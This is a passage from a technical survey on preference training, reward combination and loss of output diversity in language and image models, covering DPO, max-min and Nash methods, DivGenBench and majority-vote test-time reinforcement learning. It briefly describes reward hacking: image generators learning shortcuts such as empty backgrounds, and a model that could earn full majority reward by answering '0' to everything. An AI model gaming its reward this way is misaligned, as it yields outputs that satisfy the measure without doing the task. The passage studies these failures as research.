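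DPO has a similar problem. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained language models on conflicting opinions and tracked the gap between DPO's implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected answers. The gap grew when the chosen answer expressed the most common opinion, but was negative and kept falling when the chosen answer expressed the least common one.

One reward can't rank the same two answers in opposite orders, so a negative gap for the minority does not by itself show that DPO failed. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer, a perfectly fitted reward puts it ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the gap for the other 40 per cent is −0.41. A more informative test is whether the model expresses each opinion about as often as people hold it.

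### Matching a group's opinions

Yao and colleagues ran this check using survey questions on global issues and the distribution of answers in three countries. GPT-3.5 turned the questions and answers into short conversations. The models learned to state an opinion, such as "somewhat good job", and then write a response that supports it.

The researchers' own method, group distributional preference optimisation, trains these two steps separately. For a question x, an opinion b and responses y, its loss is the sum of two parts:

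- **Calibration:** the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the opinions and the real shares in the group, plus a standard penalty, −log p(b|x), for giving an opinion in the data a low probability.
- **Preference:** the DPO loss with b as an extra input, so that the model learns which response fits that opinion.

Each preference applies only to the matching opinion, so two people who disagree no longer train the model in opposite directions. The approach resembles the conditioning that Jang and colleagues used for images, except that the model selects the condition itself, in proportion to the group's opinions.

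The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the opinions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model and the real ones. The distance is 0 when two distributions match.

| Country | Imitating example answers | DPO | Group distributional preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

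DPO moved the model much further from the group's real opinions than simple imitation did. The new method came closest in every country, which is unsurprising because its calibration loss trains directly on the target shares. When Yao and colleagues used only the preference loss, the model did not learn the right distribution.

The distances measure only the opinion that the model states first. According to GPT-4o, 57 to 59 per cent of the responses then expressed that opinion, compared with 39 to 47 per cent under DPO. A model can therefore state a well-calibrated mix of opinions while many of its responses express something else.

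The method also needs a separate model for each group, and data in which each response comes with an explicit opinion or rating. Matching a group's opinions makes most sense for representing that group, such as predicting its survey answers, and less for satisfying individual users. In the example with the bland output, a model that matched the group would sample the favourites in proportion to group size, giving an average value of only 0.345.

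### Raising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group and choose the policy π that maximises

the lowest group's average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

If the groups are unknown, the method first assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

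The test of the max-min method used three pairs of simulated groups, a 7-billion-parameter language model and 50 prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the max-min policies beat the original model in 54.5 to 60.0 per cent of comparisons, depending on the group. Policies trained with a single reward learned from a 10:1 mix of the groups won only 45 to 46 per cent for the minority groups. But the max-min policies learned from equal numbers of people in each group, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward learned from a 1:1 mix. Policies trained with that reward won 52.0 to 56.0 per cent. The largest gain over them was from 52.0 to 60.0 per cent for one group, and most of the others were between 1 and 3 points, which is small for 50 prompts.

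Protecting the worst-off group does not always protect variety. In the earlier example, sampling the three favourites equally often gives every group an average reward of 0.333. If the bland output gives every group a higher reward than that, the max-min policy always produces it. The max-min rule also ignores group size, so a group with 1 per cent of users gets the same protection as one with 60 per cent. Like the minimum over an ensemble, the rule requires reward models with comparable zero points.

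### Nash learning from pairwise preferences

A single reward always puts outputs in a consistent order, but a population's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups rank three outputs A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids fitting a reward. It treats training as a game between two policies and looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

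maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an output from π to one from π′. For the cycle above, the solution is to produce A, B and C equally often, because any other mix would lose to some opponent. In practice, a policy usually trains against earlier versions of itself, with a KL penalty for both players.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, about 2.5 at s = 5, and keeps this guarantee no matter how close the policy must stay to the reference model. The proof relies on the Nash policy winning at least half the time against every allowed opponent, including the policy with the highest average value.

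This guarantee covers average value but not variety. The bland output in the earlier example beats every group's favourite, so without a KL penalty, Nash learning would always produce it. If we remove the bland output, Nash learning always produces A, because A beats B by 52.5 to 47.5 and C by 57.5 to 42.5. The 60 per cent of people whose favourite is B or C then get nothing they value. Nash learning mixes outputs when preferences form a cycle, but different favourites alone are not enough to make it do so.

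Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapted Nash learning to image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic and report better results than existing preference-based methods. The exact update requires each image's average win rate against the previous policy, which is hard to estimate, so they use single winners and losers instead. The resulting loss is close to DPO's, but its reference blends the original model with the previous policy, and the pairs are new images from that previous policy. Either change could explain the improvement even if human preferences contained no cycles. And if the judge that labels the new pairs gives each image a single score, its choices can't form a cycle.

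### A calibrated set of rewards

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues keep several reward functions and train a policy on each. They call a weighted set of rewards pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the rewards that score one output higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the example with the bland output, one reward per group, weighted 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, would reproduce every percentage in the table if ties count as half.

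The method needs only the vote split on each pair, not who gave each label. The set of rewards can be small. The number needed does not depend on the number of people and grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared gap between the rewards' shares and people's shares. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers build the set step by step. They train the first reward on the vote shares, train each later one on the remaining error, and readjust all the weights after each addition.

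They tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sets of two to four rewards matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward could, and the gains tapered off at around six. The comparison assigns all of a single reward's vote to the output with the higher score, so a single reward can never match a 60–40 split. A Bradley-Terry model can express such a split through the gap between its scores. The result therefore shows that several policies do better than one that always follows the same ranking, but not that they do better than every kind of reward model.

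The rewards in a set ranked outputs differently. On 100 outputs for each of 50 prompts, the rank correlations between rewards ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 for MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 for a dataset of Reddit summaries.

Developers can show an output from each policy, let users pick the policy that suits them, or sample a policy according to its weight. Only the first two would give everyone their favourite in the earlier example. On highly contested questions, the researchers suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than any of these.

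They also proved that developers can remove rewards that disagree unusually often with the population, with only a limited loss of calibration. This could keep out extreme views, but it might also remove the rewards of a small group with legitimate, unusual tastes.

Even perfect calibration leaves important facts unknown, such as how many people like an output best. If half of people rank three outputs A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if all six possible rankings are equally common. B is nobody's favourite in the first population but the favourite of a third of people in the second. A calibrated set could fit either population, so it might represent a popular output as a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

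Asking people to pick the best of three outputs would distinguish these populations, and asking each person for a second comparison would also help. In the evenly divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the mixed population only a third of those who prefer A to B do.

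## Whether training on combined rewards reduces diversity

A developer with several rewards can average them and train one policy on the result, or train a separate policy on each. The single policy favours outputs that score fairly well on every reward, while separate policies keep outputs that score very well on one. Whether averaging also makes the outputs less diverse depends on how strongly the developer optimises the average.

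### The averaged reward as a geometric mean

Under the KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. Let π₁ to π_K be the optimal policies for K rewards, all with the same reference model and the same β. Multiplying the K probabilities of an output and taking the K-th root gives

(π₁ × … × π_K)^(1/K) = π_ref × exp(r̄/β) / constant,

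where r̄ is the mean of the K rewards and the constant depends only on the prompt. Once the probabilities sum to one, this is the optimal policy for the mean reward. Training on the mean therefore yields the normalised geometric mean of the policies that each reward would yield alone.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives this kind of rule for language models, and *DeRaDiff* (2026) does the same for image generators. The result depends on using a KL penalty to limit drift from the reference model. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) proves that under some other penalties, no method of merging the separate policies always recovers the optimum.

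A geometric mean is small if any one of its factors is close to zero, so an output needs support from every policy. A developer can instead keep the policies separate and pick one at random for each answer. An output's probability is then the ordinary average of the probabilities the policies give it, so support from one policy is enough.

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs with equal reference probabilities. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and 0.6, and another scores them 0, 1 and 0.6. The table shows the optimal policies at β = 0.1.

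| Output | Policy for reward 1 | Policy for reward 2 | Mixture of the two | Policy for the averaged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First favourite | 98.2% | 0.004% | 49.1% | 21.2% |
| Second favourite | 0.004% | 98.2% | 49.1% | 21.2% |
| Compromise | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 57.6% |

Optimising the averaged reward produces the compromise in 58 per cent of outputs, although neither policy alone would produce it more than 2 per cent of the time. Pooled preference labels can similarly favour a bland output that is nobody's first choice.

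However, the averaged policy is the most diverse here by the entropy measure described earlier. Its effective number of outputs is 2.65, compared with 2.16 for the mixture and 1.09 for either policy trained on a single reward. Favouring a compromise therefore does not by itself cause mode collapse.

### The effect of optimisation strength

The averaged policy becomes less diverse than the mixture once β falls below about 0.05. At β = 0.02, the averaged policy gives the compromise output 99 per cent of the probability, and its effective number of outputs falls to 1.08. The mixture still has two, because each of its policies concentrates on a different output.

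At β = 0.1, the policy trained on the averaged reward is more diverse mainly because the two rewards largely cancel. Each reward ranges from 0 to 1, but their average ranges only from 0.5 to 0.6, so training with the same β moves the policy much less from the reference model. Its KL divergence from that model is 0.12, compared with 1.01 for each single-reward policy.

The comparison is fairer when the averaged policy and the mixture have the same KL divergence, which happens if β is lowered to about 0.06 for the averaged reward and left at 0.1 for the mixture. Both then have about 2.2 effective outputs, but the compromise output receives 73 per cent of the probability under the averaged reward and 2 per cent under the mixture. When every output starts equally likely, the KL divergence fixes the entropy, so the combination rule can only change which outputs receive the probability. When the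 starting probabilities are unequal, the rule can also change the entropy.

Small details of a training recipe can change how strongly it optimises the reward. Adding two rewards instead of averaging them has the same effect as halving β, and in the example it raises the compromise's share at β = 0.1 from 58 to 79 per cent.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, can have an even larger effect. The averaged reward has a standard deviation about one-ninth that of either original reward. If a developer rescaled it to match, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would produce the compromise more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide because GRPO recalculates the standard deviation throughout training, but it shows that normalisation can undo the weaker optimisation that would otherwise result from averaging.

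Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) encountered this effect in *PoEM* when they tested the rule on real policies. They trained a separate small Qwen language model on each of 20 automatic measures of text, such as formality and readability. They then combined the models' probabilities at each step of writing to predict what training on a mix of the measures would produce. Across several kinds of reward, the combined models recovered most of the gain from direct training, often with errors similar to the difference between two training runs.

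But when the training method discarded the reward's scale, the plain combination stayed too close to the reference model, because the separate models had changed in different directions and their changes partly cancelled in the average. Training directly on the mixed reward, by contrast, moved a model about as far as training on a single reward did. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore added a setting that scales up the combined change.

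*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure towards mode collapse, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it. This pressure exists whether the policy is trained on one reward or several. Experiments that compare training on one reward with training on two should therefore measure how far each policy has moved from its starting point.

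### Measuring collapse with DivGenBench

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark called DivGenBench to measure how preference training narrows an image generator. It has 3,200 prompts, split equally between faces, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones. Most prompts name the variation they want, such as "an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows" or a painting in the Rococo style. Each group has its own measure:

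- Identity Divergence Score: the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the generated faces, over all pairs. A lower score means more varied faces.
- Artistic Style Coverage: an estimate of how much of a collection of real paintings the generated images would match in style if the model produced unlimited samples, divided by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.
- Spatial Dispersion Index: one minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in different images for the same prompt.
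- Photographic Variance Score: the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images, added together.

Only the layout measure compares images made from the same prompt. The others mainly test whether the generator still varies its images when the prompts differ. A generator could do well on these and still produce nearly the same image every time for any one prompt.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Dev, an openly available image generator, either on the preference scorer HPS alone or on HPS together with CLIP Score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. They used four training methods. Two of them, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, adapt GRPO to image generators. Liu, He and Li (2026) explain in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* that Flow-GRPO adds randomness to the steps that turn noise into an image, because GRPO has to explore different outputs for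 the same prompt. The other two methods were SRPO, which uses a much shorter training run, and D²-Align, which Chen and colleagues developed.

| Method | Reward | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | None | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
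| Flow-GRPO | HPS | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | HPS | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| SRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| D²-Align | HPS | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| D²-Align | HPS and CLIP | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

Training on HPS alone with either Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO reduced diversity on all four measures. Adding CLIP as a second reward restored some diversity on all four measures for Flow-GRPO and on three for DanceGRPO, but DanceGRPO's style coverage fell further. With both rewards, both models still covered fewer styles and had less varied layouts and tones than the original model.

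The second reward did not consistently help the other methods. Adding CLIP made SRPO less diverse on three measures, while D²-Align improved slightly on two and declined slightly on two. The benefit therefore appeared mainly in the models that had lost the most diversity.

Weaker optimisation of HPS could explain much of that benefit. The original model's HPS score was 0.310. DanceGRPO raised it to 0.361 with HPS alone but only to 0.333 with both rewards. Flow-GRPO raised it to 0.367 with HPS alone and 0.343 with both. Training lasted 300 steps in every case, so matching the number of steps did not equalise the gains in HPS.

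With DanceGRPO, CLIP Score was lower after training on HPS and CLIP Score together (0.286) than after training on HPS alone (0.293), and both scores were below the original model's 0.315. The added reward may therefore have helped diversity more by interfering with HPS than by improving how well the model follows prompts. With Flow-GRPO, CLIP Score rose from 0.283 to 0.317, so better prompt following is a more plausible part of the explanation. HPS is a CLIP model fine-tuned on human preferences, so the two rewards may share some errors.

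### Correcting one scorer's bias

Chen and colleagues think the main cause of the collapse is a bias in the reward model, HPS, which tends to give high scores to smooth, glossy images even when the prompt asks for another style. When they added "realistic" to the prompt for a glossy image, the image's score fell, which suggested that changing the prompt could correct the reward.

D²-Align learns such a change instead of relying on hand-picked words. HPS converts the prompt and the image into embeddings and scores how closely they point in the same direction. The method learns one vector, b, and uses it to replace the prompt's embedding e with

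e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋),

where e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b, each rescaled to length 1. In the first stage, the generator stays fixed, and 3,000 training steps adjust b so that the generator's own images score highly. In the second stage, b stays fixed, and the generator trains for 20 steps on the corrected score.

The first stage adapts the scorer to images the generator makes before preference training narrows their range. This may weaken the incentive to replace those images with a single glossy style, although the objective for b does not directly measure diversity.

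With HPS as the only reward, D²-Align raised the HPS score to 0.343, and the model did better than the original on all four diversity measures. This is good evidence that training on one reward does not have to reduce diversity. It is weaker evidence for the correction, because D²-Align and SRPO trained for 20 steps while the GRPO methods trained for 300. SRPO also did better than the original on three diversity measures, although its HPS score fell to 0.296.

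Other comparisons were better controlled because they changed the scorer's bias while keeping the training method the same. The paper's method did worse without the correction, and adding the learned vector to DanceGRPO, with its other settings unchanged, gave a better balance between image quality and diversity.

Twenty human evaluators also noticed the differences when they looked at 80 sets of images and chose which of five models best reflected the variety requested. For photographic tone, they chose D²-Align 33.7 per cent of the time, the original FLUX 26.7 per cent, DanceGRPO 10.3 per cent and Flow-GRPO 7.7 per cent. For artistic style, they chose D²-Align 37.3 per cent of the time, FLUX 18.2 per cent and Flow-GRPO 8.6 per cent.

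### What a second reward adds

A second reward can also protect qualities that the first one ignores. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) trained image generators on GenEval, which tests whether images show the requested objects. The generators learned to draw the right objects, but against simplified or empty backgrounds. Adding HPS as a second reward kept the objects and brought back richer scenes.

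The evidence for the richer scenes is a set of example images. A detailed background in one image does not show that several images for the same prompt differ from each other. Liang and colleagues also found that the second reward delayed the shortcuts, but that the shortcuts could still take over after enough training. They therefore recommend stopping early.

Here, too, adding rewards slowed progress on each one. In a test with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method scored 0.976 on GenEval when trained on GenEval alone, and 0.924 when trained on GenEval, HPS and CLIP with equal weights. GRPO's score fell from 0.962 to 0.771. All runs lasted 300 iterations, but the three-reward runs also drew prompts from three datasets, so the rewards were not the only difference.

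A KL penalty had a similar delaying effect. Runs with and without the penalty showed much the same shortcuts once they reached similar rewards. Comparing models after the same number of steps can therefore make a penalty, or a second reward, seem to prevent shortcuts when it has only slowed training.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that combining rewards reduces reward hacking only to a limited extent. Its experiment kept the rewards the same and changed how training used them. The method does not divide by the spread of rewards within each prompt's group, and it gives small differences in reward proportionally less influence. On FLUX, it scored 0.67 on GenEval, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO with the same reward configuration. This shows how much the optimisation method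 can matter, but not whether the images became more varied, because GenEval measures accuracy.

Using several rewards may also keep training from stalling. GRPO learns nothing from a group of outputs that all receive the same reward. Suppose it samples eight answers, each with a 5 per cent chance of being correct. About 66 per cent of groups will contain no correct answer and so provide no signal. If each answer also has a 50 per cent chance of earning a second, independent reward, all eight answers will receive the same pair of rewards in only about 0.5 per cent of groups. A second reward that always matched the first would not help.

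This extra signal is useful only if the second reward is worth learning, because in groups where every answer is wrong, the policy learns only how to earn that reward. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that training a search agent collapsed when the only reward was for answer accuracy, but not when there were several rewards. The book's experiments used only one or a few graphics processors, and a training run can avoid collapse without preserving a wide range of good answers.

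### Single rewards that preserve diversity

The strongest evidence that a single reward need not narrow outputs comes from a method that leaves the generator unchanged. Image generators start from random noise, and some starting points lead to better images than others. In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) trained a network to adjust this noise. The method keeps the overall size of the noise fixed and penalises large adjustments, which limits how far the distribution can move.

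Kim and colleagues trained separate networks for the Aesthetic Score, PickScore and ImageReward, using the fast image generator SDXL-Turbo. All three rewards improved. PickScore rose from 21.93 to 22.72, about three-quarters of the gain from picking the best of 800 images. ImageReward rose from 0.76 to 1.02, nearly 60 per cent of the corresponding gain. They report that the images generated for each prompt did not become less varied.

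The same approach slightly reduced diversity when used to design protein structures. The reward measured whether a protein sequence could be expected to fold into the generated structure. For the smaller of two generators, the share of structures that passed this test rose from 15 to 31 per cent. The average similarity between structures rose from 0.34 to 0.38, while a measure based on the number of distinct clusters fell from 0.66 to 0.64. For the larger generator, the pass rate rose from 29 to 42 per cent and similarity from 0.35 to 0.38, with no change in the cluster measure.

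A single reward produced substantial gains with little or no measured loss of diversity. But these results may not carry over to methods that retrain the whole generator, which can move the policy much further.

### Where language models lose diversity

For language models, much of the loss of diversity can happen before training uses any reward. Karouzos and colleagues followed several versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through each stage of training. The Think and Instruct versions went through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

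The table shows the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The measure is embedding distance, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in both versions that used it. The example answers for Think came from only two other language models, while those for Instruct came from more varied sources. Instruct started from the Think model as it was after Think's first training stage, and Instruct's broader examples restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much more diversity from Instruct than it had from Think, which had less remaining.

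The stages started from different models, so the table does not show that DPO is harmless in general. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, if DPO or any of a broad family of related methods improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. A model that already gives people's preferred answers in the right proportions can therefore lose that balance, however many reward models helped to label the pairs.

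Some of the diversity Olmo 3 lost consisted of wrong answers, and the proportion varied by task. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent on one programming benchmark and less than 10 per cent on another. Diversity fell especially sharply on questions about values, by 78 per cent for Think on one set of prompts. A narrower range of answers to such questions may leave out legitimate views.

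RL-Zero's high diversity also came with lower quality. Its versions solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct. On story writing, RL-Zero was about as diverse as the base model but won only about half of its comparisons with that model. Think and Instruct won more than 97 per cent of theirs but were 63 per cent less diverse. RL-Zero had no reward for creative writing, so the result does not show what would happen to diversity if reinforcement learning improved the stories as much.

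The type of reward made some difference. Among the RL-Zero versions, training on instruction following preserved 99 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, and training on code preserved 88 per cent. These comparisons did not test different ways of combining the same rewards, but they show that a developer cannot assume the reward caused a final model's low diversity.

### Models can also be too diverse

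More diversity is not always better, because a model can vary its answers more than people do. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with a target population using the collision ratio:

R = probability that two of the model's answers match / probability that two people's answers match.

A ratio of 1 means the model is as diverse as the people. A ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices as they do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse.

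The researchers tested four small Gemma and Qwen models on three large opinion surveys. Three were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level. On programming problems, the researchers measured how similar the programs' structures were. Both Gemma models were too narrow and both Qwen models were too diverse, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

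Further training on human answers moved the models towards the right level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio stayed within 10 per cent of 1 on all three surveys. With fewer examples, the ratio could move further from 1. Early in training, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one American survey rose to 2.22, which means its answers were much too narrow, but it later recovered.

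A bound proved by Skobelev and colleagues explains the recovery. The gap between the model's matching probability and the population's is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the population's distribution to the model's, so a model that learns the population's distribution closely enough must also learn its level of diversity. Training to maximise a reward has no such guarantee, because its optimum may be far from the population's distribution.

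Diversity can fall partly because human judgments are biased. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators tend to prefer answers that are already likely under a base model, even among equally correct answers. Suppose every reward model learns this bias and adds a × log π_ref(y) to its score for output y. Averaging the reward models leaves the bias intact, so the outputs narrow because of the shared error rather than the combination rule. The optimal policy raises each reference probability to the power 1 + a/β before applying the rest of the reward. If a and β are both 0.1, outputs that start at 60, 30 and 10 per cent end up at about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, even when the rest of the reward treats them equally.

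### Testing the combination rule alone

To isolate the effect of the combination rule, an experiment needs to use the same reward models, starting model and prompts for each rule. It also needs to compare the diversity of policies that have moved equally far from the reference model. Chen and colleagues' comparison of HPS alone with HPS plus CLIP does not isolate that effect, because it adds a reward and changes how far training pushes HPS. Liang and colleagues' comparison has the same problem and does not measure diversity.

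Tamboli et al. and Eisenstein et al. isolated the effect of the rule for combining rewards in the comparisons described earlier, but they judged the results mainly by quality. In Eisenstein et al.'s dialogue experiment, training on the ensemble's mean produced about as many lists as training on some of its individual members, so averaging neither caused nor prevented the narrowing toward lists.

The closest image experiment is *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which uses several competing rewards, such as one for each of seven colours. No single image can satisfy them all, so the method takes each reward's score from the best image in a set. After training, a batch contained a strong example of every colour. On prompts for pictures of people, the method also represented perceived race and gender more evenly than the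 original model and matched reinforcement-learning baselines, without lowering image quality. This is direct evidence that the way rewards are credited can affect diversity. But the method makes two changes at once, keeping the rewards separate and scoring images as a set rather than individually.

Researchers could test this more directly by training one policy on the mean of two rewards and a separate policy on each, then adjusting β until the mean-reward policy and a mixture of the two separate policies had the same KL divergence from the reference model. They would need to measure both overall diversity and how often each system produced the outputs that only one reward favours. In the three-output example, entropy alone would not distinguish a policy that mostly gives the compromise from a mixture that almost never does.

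## Rewarding answers that agree with the majority

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which also rewards agreement with the majority but uses a language model's own answers as the votes. The model samples many answers to a question and takes the most common one as correct. Each sample that matches it earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The method needs no labels, so developers can train a model on the test questions themselves. "Majority" here means the most common answer, even if it has less than half the votes.

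Rewarding answers that agree with the majority often raises accuracy sharply. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, tried the method with seven models and six sets of questions and found an average gain of 20.4 percentage points. One model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 31.0 to 71.7 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Exceptions included a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy fell from 23.5 to 21.2 per cent on graduate-level science questions. Some of the gain may come from models learning to present answers in the expected format.

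### When the majority is right

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for a question with only two possible answers, the majority of a very large sample is right if the model answers correctly more than half the time and wrong if it does so less than half the time. Taking more samples reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a model's tendency towards the wrong answer. At 60 per cent accuracy, the majority is right 79 per cent of the time with 15 samples and 98 per cent of the time with 101. At 40 per cent accuracy, the figures are 21 and 2 per cent.

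When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with well under half the votes. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time, the vote will usually be right.

Mehrish and Vascon point out that scattered errors help even when the vote picks a wrong answer. Suppose 30 per cent of samples give one wrong answer, 20 per cent give the right answer and the other 50 per cent are scattered over many wrong ones. The reward favours the most common wrong answer and penalises the right one, but it also correctly penalises the scattered half. The vote does most harm when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

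### How GRPO treats dissenters

Suppose a share v of the group gives the majority answer. The mean reward is v and the standard deviation is √(v(1 − v)), so the GRPO advantages are

supporters: (1 − v) / √(v(1 − v)) = √((1 − v)/v)

dissenters: (0 − v) / √(v(1 − v)) = −√(v/(1 − v)).

| Majority share v | Advantage of each supporter | Advantage of each dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.53 | −0.65 |
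| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 |

When 90% of answers agree with the majority (v = 0.9), training pushes each dissenting answer down nine times as hard as it pushes each majority answer up. The total push is equal in both directions because there are nine majority answers for every dissenting one.

The same arithmetic applies when rewards come from true labels and 90 per cent of the samples are correct, but the heavy penalty then does no harm because the other samples are wrong. Under majority rewards, the one sample in ten that is heavily penalised may be the only correct one.

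### Convergence on the first majority

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, under certain conditions, the policy ends up giving only the answer that was most common at the start. Their argument builds on the exact solution for KL-penalised training. If the majority answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). The next round of voting uses the new policy, which gives that answer more often, and training then multiplies its odds again.

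The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that its probability rises at every step. The probability of all other answers then shrinks towards zero by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. That rate applies to an idealised run in which every round fully optimises the reward. Real updates move only part of the way, and the winning answer's probability could rise at every step yet level off below 1.

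In this limit, the policy can still reach the winning answer in several ways, because different solutions that lead to it keep their original proportions relative to one another.

The proof also assumes that each round's KL penalty is measured from the latest policy. A penalty measured from the original model would stop the process, but often only after the majority answer's probability is close to 100 per cent. If that answer starts with a probability of 60 per cent, its optimal probability is about 80 per cent at β = 1 but more than 99.99 per cent at β = 0.1.

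Rewarding majority answers can move accuracy well above or below that of the initial vote, where it would settle if each question simply converged on its first majority. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a result from *TTRL* in which majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. In longer runs, however, a study by He and colleagues found that accuracy eventually fell. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics questions, and majority rewards at first worked as well as true labels or better. Then the majority reward kept rising while accuracy dropped. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

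Both results are possible because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one question changes its answers to others. In the worst case, the model learns a habit that makes its answers to each question agree. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model that answers "0" to every problem would earn the full majority reward.

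In He and colleagues' tests, 600-step runs stayed stable with 32 or 128 training questions but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. Accuracy on other benchmarks improved even when they trained on 32 questions for which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Wilson and colleagues explain how training on wrong majority votes can still help. A training step adds up the updates from a batch of questions, and at practical batch sizes a question's own update accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong votes therefore matter mainly if they push the model in the same direction.

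Researchers compared the training updates produced by majority votes and by true labels, using the same sampled answers from five models. The two updates could differ a lot on any single question, but their averages pointed in the same direction to within measurement error. In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of those questions.

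The kind of error mattered more than how common it was. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the true labels at random, the average update kept its direction, though in theory it shrinks to 40 per cent of its size. When they flipped the same share but chose the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers, the direction changed substantially. Averaging over questions removes independent errors but leaves shared ones, just as averaging over reward models does. Rewards from a learned reward model also matched the true labels less well than the votes did, because such a model favours the same kind of answer on every question.

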